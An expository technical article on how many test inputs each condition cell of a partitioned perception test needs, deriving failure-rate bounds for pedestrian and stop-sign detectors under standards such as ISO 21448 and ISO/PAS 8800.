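# Sample sizes and failure-rate bounds for each cell of a partitioned perception test

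## What a failure bound for one cell claims

A perception component is the part of an automated system that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. In a car, it might take an image from the front camera and return a box around each pedestrian. Developers usually build such components by fitting a model to many labelled examples, which is called machine learning. These models still make some errors however long they are trained, so testers want to know how often they fail. A single overall failure rate can hide the fact that a detector works well by day and badly at night in the rain, so testers sort their inputs by condition and examine each group separately. Each group then holds only part of the test data, and testers can conclude less from a smaller group.

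### Attributes, cells and failures

An attribute is a property of an input with a fixed list of values, such as lighting (day or night) or weather (dry, rain or fog). All inputs that share one combination of values, such as night and rain, form a cell. The cells form a partition if every input falls in exactly one of them. Together they should cover the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the developer designed the system for. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, builds such a partition for automatic train operation and gives each class a probability for how often it occurs in operation. That probability is the cell share, w_c for cell c.

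Take a pedestrian detector with the two attributes above. They give six cells, and the shares here are assumptions.

| Cell | Lighting | Weather | Share w_c | Inputs per 10,000 in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| day-dry | day | dry | 0.60 | 6,000 |
| day-rain | day | rain | 0.12 | 1,200 |
| day-fog | day | fog | 0.03 | 300 |
| night-dry | night | dry | 0.19 | 1,900 |
| night-rain | night | rain | 0.05 | 500 |
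| night-fog | night | fog | 0.01 | 100 |

Each cell's share is its fraction of the inputs, which can differ from its fraction of driving time. If fewer people walk on wet nights, the night-rain cell has a smaller share of pedestrian images than of driving time.

An input in this example is one camera frame with a pedestrian in or near the vehicle's path. The detector passes if one of its boxes overlaps, by at least a chosen amount, the box that a human annotator drew around the person, and fails otherwise. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026), which tests car detectors for LiDAR (a laser scanner), requires the space common to both boxes to be at least half of the space they cover together.

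Other choices in how a failure is defined change the failure rate without any change in the detector. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, take a component that recognises stop signs and count a missed sign as a failure only if the component gave no warning that its output might be wrong. If only missed pedestrians count as failures, a useless detector that filled every image with boxes of all sizes would never fail, so false alarms need their own definition of failure and their own limit. Limiting wrong detections can, in turn, exclude many correct ones. Patel and Jung limited the share of wrong detections among those that the system accepts. In their frame-by-frame evaluation, the thresholds that they carried over from another condition and that met a 1 percent limit let through at most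 29 percent of the correct detections.

### Where the probability comes from

A detector of this kind returns the same boxes if it gets the same frame twice. Kläs and colleagues say that existing safety standards set no probability targets for software because it fails in this systematic way, while hardware wears out at random. The randomness in a perception test comes from the input, since nobody knows which frame the camera will deliver next and the detector fails on some frames.

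The failure rate of a cell, p_c, is the probability that the component fails on an input drawn from the operational distribution inside that cell. The operational distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use, both across cells and within them. For the night-rain cell, p_c is the fraction of pedestrian frames the component would miss in an endless record of rainy nights, with each kind of frame as common as it is in real use. It is a probability per input, so it lies between 0 and 1. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) warns against mixing such a probability with a rate per mile or per hour, which has no upper limit and needs a different statistical model.

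Testers see only n_c inputs from the cell and count k_c failures among them. Suppose they try 50 frames from rainy nights and the detector finds the pedestrian in all of them. The observed frequency is 0, but it would be a mistake to report that as the failure rate, because a detector with a true rate of 1 percent gets through 50 independent inputs without a miss with probability 0.99^50, about 61 percent. The chance is still 36 percent at a true rate of 2 percent, and 7.7 percent at 5 percent. It falls to 5 percent at a true rate of about 5.8 percent, so 50 clean inputs rule out a higher rate at 95 percent confidence. They do very little to distinguish a detector that meets a 1 percent limit from one that fails at four times that rate.

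### What "at most 1 percent at 95 percent confidence" means

Suppose the testers go on to try many more night-rain frames and report a failure rate of at most 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. The 1 percent is an upper confidence bound, a number that they compute from n_c and k_c. The 95 percent describes the rule by which they compute it. Write U_c for the bound and d for the error probability, here 0.05. A valid rule satisfies

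P(U_c < p_c) ≤ d

for every possible value of p_c. The probability refers to repetitions of the whole test with fresh inputs, while p_c stays fixed. If the true rate were above 1 percent, at most 5 in 100 such repetitions would end with a bound of 1 percent or less.

The report does not mean that p_c lies below 1 percent with a probability of 95 percent. Suppose a supplier tests 100 versions of a detector, of which 90 have a failure rate just over the limit and 10 never fail. A valid rule may wrongly clear 5 percent of the 90, which is four or five versions, and it clears all 10 good ones. Nearly a third of the cleared versions then exceed the limit, even though the testers used a valid rule every time.

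Giving a probability for p_c itself requires the Bayesian approach, in which an assessor first states how plausible each value is. Zhao and colleagues describe a cautious variant, conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only partial prior knowledge and then takes the worst conclusion compatible with it. They also note that Bayesian results are usually sensitive to the prior. The bounds here need no prior, but they support only the weaker claim about repetitions.

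The bound is also not an estimate of the failure rate, since detectors with true rates of 0.1 percent and 0.9 percent both satisfy "at most 1 percent". Failing to establish the bound doesn't show that the detector exceeds the limit. Patel and Jung's test therefore returns "applicable" if the upper bound is at or below the limit, "not applicable" if a lower bound is above it, and "not determined" if there is too little data to establish either. When they treated whole recorded sequences as the units of evidence, only 5 of their 240 outcomes were decided. The other 235 reflect a shortage of data and should not be read as failures of the detector.

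### The two conditions

Every bound of this kind assumes that the inputs are independent draws, so that, given p_c, the result on one input carries no information about the result on another. Fifty successive frames of one man at a crossing violate this assumption badly, because a detector that misses him in one frame will probably miss him in the next. Zhao and colleagues allow the unit to be a trip, a mission or a scenario, provided that the assessor can justify treating those units as independent and identically distributed.

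The test inputs must also be drawn from the same distribution as the inputs in operation. Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that gets 95 percent of cat pictures and 85 percent of dog pictures right. Its measured accuracy is 94 percent on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, and 86 percent if the proportions are reversed. In Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats at about 3 to 4, the accuracy is 90.7 percent.

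The two animals can stand for two kinds of input in one cell. The tester with 900 cats expects 60 failures in 1,000 pictures, and the standard calculation then gives an upper bound of about 7.4 percent at 95 percent confidence. The true failure rate is 9.3 percent, so the bound is wrong even though the arithmetic is right. More pictures in the same proportions would only bring the bound closer to 6 percent, further from the true rate.

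Good engineering practice often breaks this condition on purpose. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for a stop-sign detector, includes in its verification data extra images from the extremes of each attribute, combinations that experts consider hard, such as fog with an obscured sign in low light, and altered images where real ones are not available. Such tests are a sensible way to find weaknesses, but nobody can turn their results into a failure rate without knowing how often each of those images would occur on the road. Zhao and colleagues point out that full coverage, meaning that testers have tried every kind of situation on their list, also leaves the remaining risk unknown. They add that tests on a partition can support a failure rate if the assessor brings in the distribution both within the cells and across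 them.

The failure bound must also allow for inputs outside the partition, such as snow, which none of the six cells covers. Kläs and colleagues consider a detector built for German roads that may cross into France, and they assume that it fails on every input outside its intended scope. With a target failure rate of 0.2 percent and an estimated 0.05 percent of inputs out of scope, the test has to show a failure rate of at most about 0.15 percent on the rest. Under the same assumption, snow in 0.5 percent of all frames would use up half of a 1 percent failure allowance in the pedestrian example.

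Both conditions assume that the detector and its pattern of use stay the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, Strigini (2025) points out that the best-known calculation of how far cars must drive without accidents to prove their safety assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". A new software version or a launch in another city puts the old bound in doubt.

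### Where the limit comes from

The 1 percent in the example is the failure limit L, the highest failure rate that the safety argument allows. A developer or regulator decides how much harm is tolerable for the whole vehicle, and engineers derive L from that decision, not from measurements of the detector.

Kläs and colleagues start from a general criterion for acceptable risk, such as positive risk balance, which demands that the automated system cause less harm than it prevents. From this they derive a target for a safety function, for example stopping at stop signs. They then find the component's share of that target with established methods like fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back through the combinations of faults that can cause it. In their example, the component's target failure rate is 0.002 and the demanded confidence is 99.99 percent, so it must miss fewer than 149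 signs in 100,000 test images. A component exactly at the target would miss 200 on average, so the high confidence requirement lowers the limit by about 50. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) use a model that links perception errors to collisions. With it they can calculate the perception quality needed for a desired mean time between vehicle failures, or the mean time between failures that results from a given perception quality.

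A calculation with assumed figures shows how such a derivation goes. Let the vehicle be allowed one collision with a pedestrian per 10 million kilometres, and let 40 percent of that go to missed detections, with the rest reserved for wrong predictions, late braking and other hazards. That leaves 4 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per kilometre. Let the camera record on average 2 frames per kilometre with a pedestrian in or near the path, and let one missed frame end in a collision with probability 2 × 10⁻⁶, because the frames before and after it usually show the same person. The component's allowance is then

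4 × 10⁻⁸ / (2 × 2 × 10⁻⁶) = 0.01.

The probability that a miss ends in a collision is the hardest of these inputs to defend. If misses come in runs, so that the detector overlooks a person for a second or two at a time, that probability could easily be ten times higher, and the allowance falls to 0.1 percent. Hawkins faces a similar problem. He starts with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and divides by the number of signs the vehicle can expect to meet. He then needs assumptions about frame rate, speed and braking to turn the result into a requirement on frames, which is correct detection in 95 percent of frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.

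The developer still has to divide the allowance over the cells by setting a limit L_c for each one. Many divisions are possible, as long as the share-weighted limits, w_c × L_c, add up to no more than the allowance.

| Cell | Share w_c | Equal limits L_c | Contribution | Uneven limits L_c | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| day-dry | 0.60 | 1% | 0.60% | 0.5% | 0.30% |
| day-rain | 0.12 | 1% | 0.12% | 1% | 0.12% |
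| day-fog | 0.03 | 1% | 0.03% | 4% | 0.12% |
| night-dry | 0.19 | 1% | 0.19% | 1% | 0.19% |
| night-rain | 0.05 | 1% | 0.05% | 3% | 0.15% |
| night-fog | 0.01 | 1% | 0.01% | 12% | 0.12% |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 1.00% | | 1.00% |

The uneven limits are loosest in the cells where data are scarce, which makes them easier to demonstrate. But they allow the detector to miss a pedestrian in foggy darkness in 12 frames out of 100, and they depend on the shares being right. If night-fog rose from 0.01 to 0.06 of all inputs at the expense of day-dry, the uneven limits would permit an overall rate of nearly 1.6 percent, while the equal ones would still give 1 percent. Patel and Jung state that a limit that holds in every condition holds under any mix of conditions, as long as the inputs within each condition are distributed in operation as they were in the recordings. The example therefore keeps L at 1 percent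 in all six cells. Equal limits assume that a miss is equally dangerous everywhere. Since a car needs longer to stop on a wet road, a developer could have good reason to set the rain limits lower.

### What the standards ask for

The main standard for this kind of argument in road vehicles is ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that arise although nothing is broken, for instance because a camera system misreads a scene. ISO (2022) defines an acceptance criterion as a criterion that represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk. It may be qualitative or quantitative, and one example is a tolerable rate of one accident per X kilometres, taken from traffic statistics. A validation target is the value a developer uses to argue that the criterion is met, such as no hazardous behaviour in an endurance run of Y hours. *Contributing Factors to Consider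 While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022) describes it more simply as the amount of testing, in hours or representative miles. ISO gives no values for X and Y, and it asks for validation "with a sufficient level of confidence" without giving a percentage.

ISO 21448 also contains an example of a statistical argument. According to Patel and Jung, the example assumes a single environment and leaves open what holds in another, which is the question a partition is meant to address. The standard's forerunner, ISO (2019), had an annex on defining and validating an acceptable false alarm rate for automatic emergency braking.

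ISO (2024) added ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Hawkins lists many of its requirements, none of which sets a number of test inputs. Each test case must have pass/fail criteria, and the test cases must adequately verify the safety requirements within the specified input space. Developers should derive the test cases by methods such as analyzing equivalence classes, which are similar to cells. If a component meets its requirements in only part of the input space, its developers must report this to the team responsible for the larger system. A night-fog cell without a bound would probably belong in such a report. Patel and Jung add that, under ISO/PAS 8800, training and test data are not independent if nearly identical consecutive frames are split between them.

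ISO's catalogue still listed the first edition of ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) in June 2026, and the first edition of ISO/PAS 8800 was current in April 2026. Outside the automotive field, IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, does give target failure rates or probabilities. Kläs and colleagues explain that these targets apply to complete safety functions, so a developer has to derive the target for a learned component from them. ISO is also preparing ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, on how to select, apply and manage statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. It was still a draft in June 2026, with the enquiry vote closed.

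## How many test inputs one cell needs

Fifty clean frames from rainy nights cannot rule out a failure rate of 5 percent. To work out how many would rule out 1 percent, suppose that the detector's true failure rate in the cell lies exactly at the limit L. Each independent input then succeeds with probability 1 − L, and the detector gets through n_c inputs without a failure with probability (1 − L)^n_c. A detector above the limit has an even smaller chance. If the testers accept the detector only after a clean run, they wrongly accept a bad one with a probability of at most d as long as

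(1 − L)^n_c ≤ d.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − L), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n_c ≥ ln(d) / ln(1 − L).

With L = 0.01 and d = 0.05, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the testers need 299 inputs. This is a zero-failure test, because a single miss fails it.

| Failure limit L | Inputs at 95% confidence | At 99% | At 99.99% | 3/L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 | 88 | 30 |
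| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 917 | 300 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 9,206 | 3,000 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 92,099 | 30,000 |

The last column uses the rule of three, a shortcut for 95 percent confidence. For small L, ln(1 − L) is close to −L, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the required number of inputs is about 3/L. Conversely, n_c inputs with no failures give an upper bound of about 3/n_c on the failure rate. For the 50 frames, this bound is 6 percent, compared with an exact value of 5.8 percent.

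Lowering the failure-rate limit tenfold takes ten times as many inputs, but raising the confidence takes far fewer additional inputs. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, replace the 3 in the shortcut with −ln(d), which runs from 2.99 at an error probability of 5 percent to 9.21 at 0.01 percent. Testers can therefore cut the accepted error probability by a factor of 500 with about three times the data.

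The formula does not include the cell's share of operation. In the pedestrian example, night-fog makes up 1 percent of operation and day-dry 60 percent, but each needs 299 clean inputs for the same bound.

### When some inputs fail

Testers can still compute a bound if the detector misses someone. The exact method carries the names of Clopper and Pearson, who published it in 1934. It takes as the upper bound U_c the value of p that solves

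Σ C(n_c, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n_c − j) = d, with j running from 0 to k_c.

C(n_c, j) is the number of ways to pick j inputs out of n_c, and the left-hand side is the probability that a component with failure rate p fails at most k_c times. This probability shrinks as p grows, so if the failure rate is above U_c, the probability of a result at least as good as the one observed is below d. If k_c is 0, the sum has one term and the equation reduces to the zero-failure formula.

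One failure in 299 inputs raises the bound from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent. To establish the 1 percent limit, testers need 473 inputs if one fails, 628 if two fail, and 773 if three fail. Three failures in 773 inputs is an observed rate of just under 0.4 percent, well below the 1 percent limit.

The gap between the failure rate a test allows and the target rate narrows in larger tests. Kläs and colleagues set a target failure rate of 0.002 at 99.99 percent confidence for their stop-sign detector. A zero-failure test would need 4,601 images for this. They allow 148 misses in 100,000 images, which is about three quarters of the target rate.

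That count assumes that every label is correct. Kläs and colleagues suppose that 0.1 percent of the labels are wrong and, as a worst case, that every wrong label hides a miss. This uses up half of the target, so the test must show fewer than 64 misses instead of fewer than 149. In the pedestrian example, if 0.5 percent of the labels were wrong, that would leave 0.5 percent for the detector and raise the zero-failure size from 299 to 598. If 1 percent were wrong, no number of inputs would be enough. The worst case may be less extreme than it looks because, as Kläs and colleagues point out, the component often gets wrong the images that people find hard to label.

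Warnings during operation can loosen the requirement. Kläs and colleagues assume that a monitor flags 85 of about 200 failures in the test data, or over 40 percent. Because 200 failures are a small sample, the lower confidence bound on the detection rate is only about 30 percent. Counting on 30 percent raises the failure rate that the test may show from 0.0015 to 0.0021. The result now depends on two bounds, each with an error probability of 1 in 10,000, so the combined confidence is 99.98 percent instead of 99.99.

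### Why the textbook interval fails

Many introductions to statistics teach a simpler bound, which treats the observed failure rate p̂ = k_c/n_c as if it followed a normal distribution:

U_c = p̂ + 1.645 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n_c).

If the detector has no failures in 40 inputs, p̂ and the square root are both 0, so the normal formula gives an upper bound of 0. The exact bound is 7.2 percent. With one failure in 40, the normal formula gives 6.6 percent and the exact method gives 11.3 percent.

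This error can mislead a safety decision. About 45 percent of the time, a detector with a true failure rate of 2 percent will have no misses on 40 inputs, and the normal formula would then put its failure rate at 0. The formula becomes more accurate as failures accumulate, but slowly if the testers require high confidence. For 148 misses in 100,000 images at 99.99 percent confidence, it gives a bound of 0.193 percent, while the exact bound is almost 0.2 percent.

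Formulas for planning a test can inherit the problem. Wiesbrock uses a closely related interval and derives from it the number of test cases needed for a half-width h:

n ≥ (1.96/h)² × p̂, at 95 percent confidence.

The test supports the limit if the observed rate then lies below L − h. Suppose the testers expect a failure rate of 0.1 percent and set h to 0.9 percentage points, the gap between that rate and the 1 percent limit. The formula then gives 48 inputs, and the detector passes if it has no failures among them. A detector with a true failure rate of exactly 1 percent passes 62 percent of the time. Wiesbrock states the interval for large samples, and 48 inputs are not a large sample when failures are this rare. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, use exact one-sided bounds for this kind of test and note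 that approximate ones need extra care to stay on the safe side. A computer finds the exact bound instantly, so testers have little reason to use the approximation for a single cell.

### The chance that a good detector passes

The 299-input test guards against accepting a bad detector, but it can also reject a good one. A detector with a true failure rate of 0.2 percent, one fifth of the limit, has a 55 percent chance (0.998^299) of getting through all 299 inputs without a miss. The chance that a component that meets the limit passes the test is called its pass probability, or statistical power.

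| Failures allowed | Inputs needed | Pass probability at a true rate of 0.1% | At 0.2% | At 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 55% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 76% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 87% | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 93% | 46% |

All four tests accept a detector with a failure rate of 1 percent, the limit, at most 5 percent of the time. The larger tests distinguish good detectors from bad ones more reliably, so a team that can test 773 frames gains a lot by allowing three failures instead of requiring no failures in 299.

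The number of samples needed depends on how far the detector's true failure rate is below the limit. For a limit of 0.001, a true rate of 0.0005 and an error probability of 5 percent, Vaicenavicius and colleagues calculate that the detector needs 19,439 samples to have an 80 percent chance of passing. The test then allows 12 failures. A test that allows no failures needs only 2,995 samples, but this detector would pass it 22 percent of the time. Lowering the error probability to 0.5 percent raises the 19,439 samples to 35,939.

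Wiesbrock gives an approximate formula for the same purpose. With p for the expected failure rate, it reads

n ≥ (z_1 × √(p(1 − p)) + z_2 × √(L(1 − L)))² / (L − p)².

The normal-distribution values z_1 and z_2 correspond to the tolerated chances of rejecting a detector whose true failure rate is p and of accepting one whose rate is L. For chances of 20 and 5 percent, they are 0.84 and 1.645. With a limit of 1 percent, a detector whose true rate is 0.5 percent then needs about 1,990 inputs, close to the roughly 1,940 that the exact method requires. If the true rate is 0.9 percent, the formula gives about 59,000. Developers who know from their own data that a cell's failure rate is just under its limit would usually do better to improve the detector than to run that test.

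Sometimes the perception test can use only part of the allowed error probability because the rest goes to another estimate. Vaicenavicius and colleagues bound an automated braking system's collisions per kilometre by multiplying the chance of missing an obstacle by the number of obstacles per kilometre. Both factors are estimated from data and either bound can be wrong, so their error probabilities must add up to no more than the total allowed. In one case they split a total of 10 percent into 8 for the perception test and 2 for the obstacle count. If both true values are half their limits of 0.001, an 80 percent chance of success on each takes 15,922 perception samples and about 26,500 kilometres of road. They call such numbers practically manageable, though the braking system is deliberately simple and the road has only stationary obstacles.

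### Adding inputs until the cell passes

Adding frames after a miss raises the chance of accepting a detector that fails too often. Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in the 299-frame test, and the testers collect 174 more frames so they can apply the 473-input test, which allows one failure. If another miss turns up, they can go on to 628 frames and then to 773. Each test alone would accept a detector with a failure rate of exactly 1 percent at most 5 percent of the time, but the probability that it passes at least one of the four is 10.7 percent.

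Discarding the failed test and drawing 299 new frames is worse, because a detector whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 40 percent chance of passing within ten attempts. Testers who recompute the exact bound after every input, and can keep adding inputs indefinitely, will eventually accept such a detector.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) explains that the usual intervals hold for a sample size that testers fix before they see the data, but lose their guarantee if testers stop as soon as the result looks satisfactory.

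If the testers know in advance how many times they will look at the results, they can divide the error probability among the looks. With four looks at 1.25 percent each, the test sizes rise from 299 to 437, from 473 to about 640, from 628 to about 810, and from 773 to about 970. The total error probability then stays within 5 percent, and the testers may stop at whichever look the detector passes.

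Other methods let testers check the results after every input. A simple one goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. The testers choose a failure rate they hope for, say 0.2 percent, and start with a score of 1. After every clean input they multiply the score by 0.998/0.99, the ratio of the probability of a clean input at 0.2 percent to its probability at the limit of 1 percent. After every failure they multiply it by 0.002/0.01, or one fifth. They accept the detector once the score reaches 1/d, which is 20. If the detector's true failure rate is at or above the limit, the expected score never rises, so by Ville's inequality the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

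Under this rule, a detector that never fails passes after 373 inputs, and each failure adds about 200 to that number. A detector with a true failure rate of 0.2 percent needs about 620 inputs on average. But one with a rate of 0.5 percent may go through thousands of inputs without passing, because its score has almost no upward trend. Being able to stop early adds 74 inputs in the best case, and the testers should still decide at the start how much data they can collect.

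Ray and Thakkar use a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after every input. With probability 1 − d, all the intervals contain the true value simultaneously, whatever the stopping rule. They expect this method to increase the number of samples by only a small factor.

### Starting from a beta prior

A Bayesian assessor needs a prior for the failure rate. The usual choice is a beta distribution, because updating it with test results takes only addition. A prior of Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k_c, b + n_c − k_c) after k_c failures in n_c inputs.

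Beta(1, 1) treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After n_c clean inputs, the probability that p_c is at most L is then

1 − (1 − L)^(n_c + 1).

For 95 percent and a failure-rate limit of 1 percent, this takes 298 inputs, one fewer than the zero-failure test. The expected failure rate is then 1 in 300.

Other priors change the number considerably. Beta(0.5, 0.5), another common choice for an assessor without prior knowledge, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1 and lowers the requirement to about 190 clean inputs. Beta(1, 99) has a mean of 1 percent and lowers it to 200. With Beta(1, 299), the assessor is already 95 percent sure before the first test and needs no data. So the assessor has to justify the prior, for example with results from an earlier version of the detector, and show that those results still apply to the new one.

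The Bayesian result doesn't depend on why the testers stopped. If they keep testing until the probability that the detector meets the limit reaches 95 percent, it is still 95 percent, given the prior. If the detectors that come up for testing vary as the prior assumes, at least 95 percent of those that pass will meet the limit, but the share will be lower if most detectors are worse than it assumes.

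### Scores between 0 and 1

Some tests measure how badly a component did, not only whether it failed. For the pedestrian detector, the loss on a frame could be the fraction of the person's area that lies outside the detector's box, which is 0 for a perfect detection and 1 for a complete miss. The developer sets a limit on the mean loss. Binomial formulas don't apply directly, because a loss of 0.3 is neither a success nor a failure.

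Hoeffding's inequality covers any independent losses between 0 and 1. In its simplest form, the true mean exceeds the observed mean by more than h with probability at most exp(−2 × n_c × h²). A margin of 1 percentage point at 95 percent confidence requires 14,979 inputs, even if every observed loss is 0. The number is this large because the inequality must also hold for widely scattered losses, while a good detector's losses lie close to 0.

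The Hoeffding-Bentkus bound uses a sharper form of the inequality together with a later result by Vidmantas Bentkus. Write m for the observed mean loss, assumed to lie below L. The method computes two numbers and keeps the smaller:

exp(−n_c × D), with D = m × ln(m/L) + (1 − m) × ln((1 − m)/(1 − L)),

e × P(X ≤ n_c × m, rounded up), where e is about 2.718 and X is the number of failures in n_c inputs of a component with failure rate L.

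Each expression is an upper bound on the probability that a component with a mean loss of L or more would do as well as this one did. If the smaller is at most d, the testers can state that the mean loss is at most L. With no loss, the first expression becomes (1 − L)^n_c, and the testers again need 299 inputs for a limit of 1 percent. If the losses add up to 3, they need 918 inputs, compared with 773 for three plain failures. The extra 145 inputs are needed because the testers don't know how the losses are spread between 0 and 1. Empirical-Bernstein bounds, which Ray and Thakkar use, estimate that spread from the data.

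A bound on the mean loss also differs from a bound on the failure rate. A mean loss of 1 percent may come from a detector that misses one pedestrian in 100 completely, or from one that detects every pedestrian but always cuts off 1 percent of the outline. If the safety argument is about undetected pedestrians, pass or fail is the better measure.

### Limits too small to test

Some limits L are too low to test in practice because the shortcut 3/L requires too many inputs. Ray and Thakkar calculate that showing a failure rate of at most one in a billion at 95 percent confidence takes about 3 billion runs without a failure. If labeling a frame took five minutes, one annotator would need about 28,500 years of uninterrupted work to label 3 billion frames.

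They propose proving mathematically that most of the inputs cannot cause a failure and sampling only the rest. If the unproven part has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the 3 billion runs shrink to 3 million, and at 1 in a million they shrink to 3,000. These figures are calculated rather than measured in an experiment, and they assume that the operational distribution is known exactly. Their tool supports programs that compute with integers but not floating-point arithmetic, which neural networks normally use, so for now the method is of little use for a camera-based detector.

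Gottschalk and colleagues estimate how many labelled frames it would take to show directly that an automated car's perception is safer than a human driver's. They start from the 2019 figure for German traffic, about 250 million kilometres driven per death, and multiply from there to get a range.

| Step | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Metres driven per fatal accident | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 × 10¹² |
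| Metres driven per test frame | 10 | 1 |
| Factor for statistical evidence | 2.99 | 9.21 |
| Demanded gain in safety over humans | 10 | 100 |
| Perception's part of the total risk | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| Frames needed | 1.5 × 10¹² | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ |

The paper describes most of these factors as ad hoc assumptions, and the estimates span four orders of magnitude. The spacing of 1 to 10 metres between frames is a guess at how far apart two frames must be to count as separate evidence. Measuring injuries instead of deaths would cut the estimates by a factor of about 100. But even the lowest estimate is far from practical, since labelling its 1.5 trillion frames would cost 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

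The pedestrian example avoids such numbers because its limit is 1 percent per frame. That limit rests on the assumption that a missed frame leads to a collision with a probability of 2 in a million. Confirming this probability by observation would take 1.5 million missed frames without a collision, again by the rule of three. With two pedestrian frames per kilometre and a miss rate of 1 percent, the car would have to drive 75 million kilometres to collect them. A mild limit for the component makes the cell test feasible, but the safety argument still needs other support for the assumed collision probability, such as simulation or the physics of braking.

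Redundancy can also reduce the number of test inputs needed. If two detectors fail independently, the probability that both miss the same pedestrian is the product of their failure rates, so each needs to meet only the square root of the overall limit. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that, in their best case, this reduces the test data by a factor of more than 28,000. They then tested for independence by training pairs of neural networks on small image collections of letters, digits and everyday objects. Even for the most different networks, the correlation between errors was close to 0.6. With that correlation, two detectors that each miss 1 percent of pedestrians both miss the same one in about 0.6 percent of cases, compared with 0.01 percent if their errors were independent. Road scenes are far more complex than these images, so the correlation may be different there, but a developer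 who relies on independence has to show it.

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, take this route for driverless freight trains. They consider plain random sampling unsuitable for very small failure rates and cite an estimate of 10¹³ samples for a rate of 10⁻¹². Their design pairs a neural network with conventional image processing and combines three such pairs. If each channel misses 4 percent of obstacles and all channels fail independently, a pair misses 0.16 percent, and the complete system produces 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour, below the 10⁻⁷ they consider tolerable. With a correlation of 0.6 inside each pair, the same calculation gives about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, twelve times the tolerable rate, even if the three pairs are independent of one another. Two channels that work on different principles may well correlate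 less than two neural networks, but Gleirscher and colleagues require a statistical test of independence before multiplying the rates.

To check the neural network itself, they propose computing from it the classes of obstacle images it recognises, then drawing random obstacle images until every class has appeared. If further draws produce no image outside these classes, they conclude that the network has not overlooked a kind of obstacle. The zero-failure formula still applies, because an overlooked kind that makes up a fraction q of all obstacles stays hidden through n draws with probability (1 − q)^n. Finding a kind that makes up a billionth of all obstacles therefore takes about 3 billion draws at 95 percent confidence.

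## Test inputs that are not independent

The zero-failure test requires 299 independent inputs, but successive frames of one man at a crossing are not independent. Later recordings from the same evening show other people under the same street lamps, in the same rain and through the same dirt on the lens. Testers therefore learn less from each extra frame than from a frame recorded in a new place on a new day.

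Treating dependent frames as independent can invalidate the test. Suppose the detector misses exactly 1 percent of night-rain frames, and all the misses fall in about 3 percent of the recorded sequences, where it misses the pedestrian in roughly three frames out of ten. The testers record 8 sequences of 40 frames. The detector has a 77 percent chance of getting through all 320 frames without a miss, because eight sequences will usually include none of the difficult ones. If the frames were independent, the chance would be 4 percent.

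### How much a sequence is worth

The within-sequence correlation r measures how strongly two frames of one sequence resemble each other in outcome. Score each frame 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection, and let p be the failure rate. Then

r = (P(both frames fail) − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

The correlation r is 0 if frames are independent and 1 if the frames in each sequence either all fail or all succeed. When failures are rare, r is close to the chance that one frame fails given that another frame from the same sequence has failed. With p = 0.01 and r = 0.3, that chance is 31 percent, compared with 1 percent for a frame picked at random.

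The number of misses in a sequence of m frames has a variance made up of m single variances, p(1 − p) each, and m(m − 1) covariances, r × p(1 − p) each. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the sequence's observed failure rate:

(p(1 − p)/m) × (1 + (m − 1)r).

The first factor is the variance for m independent frames. The second, 1 + (m − 1)r, is the design effect, which is how many times as many frames the testers need to get the same precision as with independent frames. The effective sample size is the number of frames divided by the design effect.

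With 40 frames per sequence and r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.3 = 12.7. To match 299 independent inputs, the testers need about 3,800 frames, or 95 sequences. Labelling fewer frames from each sequence saves much of this work.

| Frames labelled per sequence | Design effect | Sequences needed | Frames to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 299 | 299 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 132 | 660 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 111 | 1,110 |
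| 40 | 12.7 | 95 | 3,800 |
| 200 | 60.7 | 91 | 18,200 |

A sequence of any length gives at most as much information as 1/r independent frames, which is 3.3 here. The table uses r = 0.3 throughout, but frames further apart in time usually resemble each other less, so labelling every fourth frame probably loses even less information than the table shows.

For sequences of unequal length, m is the sum of the squared lengths divided by the sum of the lengths. If half the sequences have 10 frames and half have 70, m is 62.5 instead of 40, and the design effect rises from 12.7 to 19.5.

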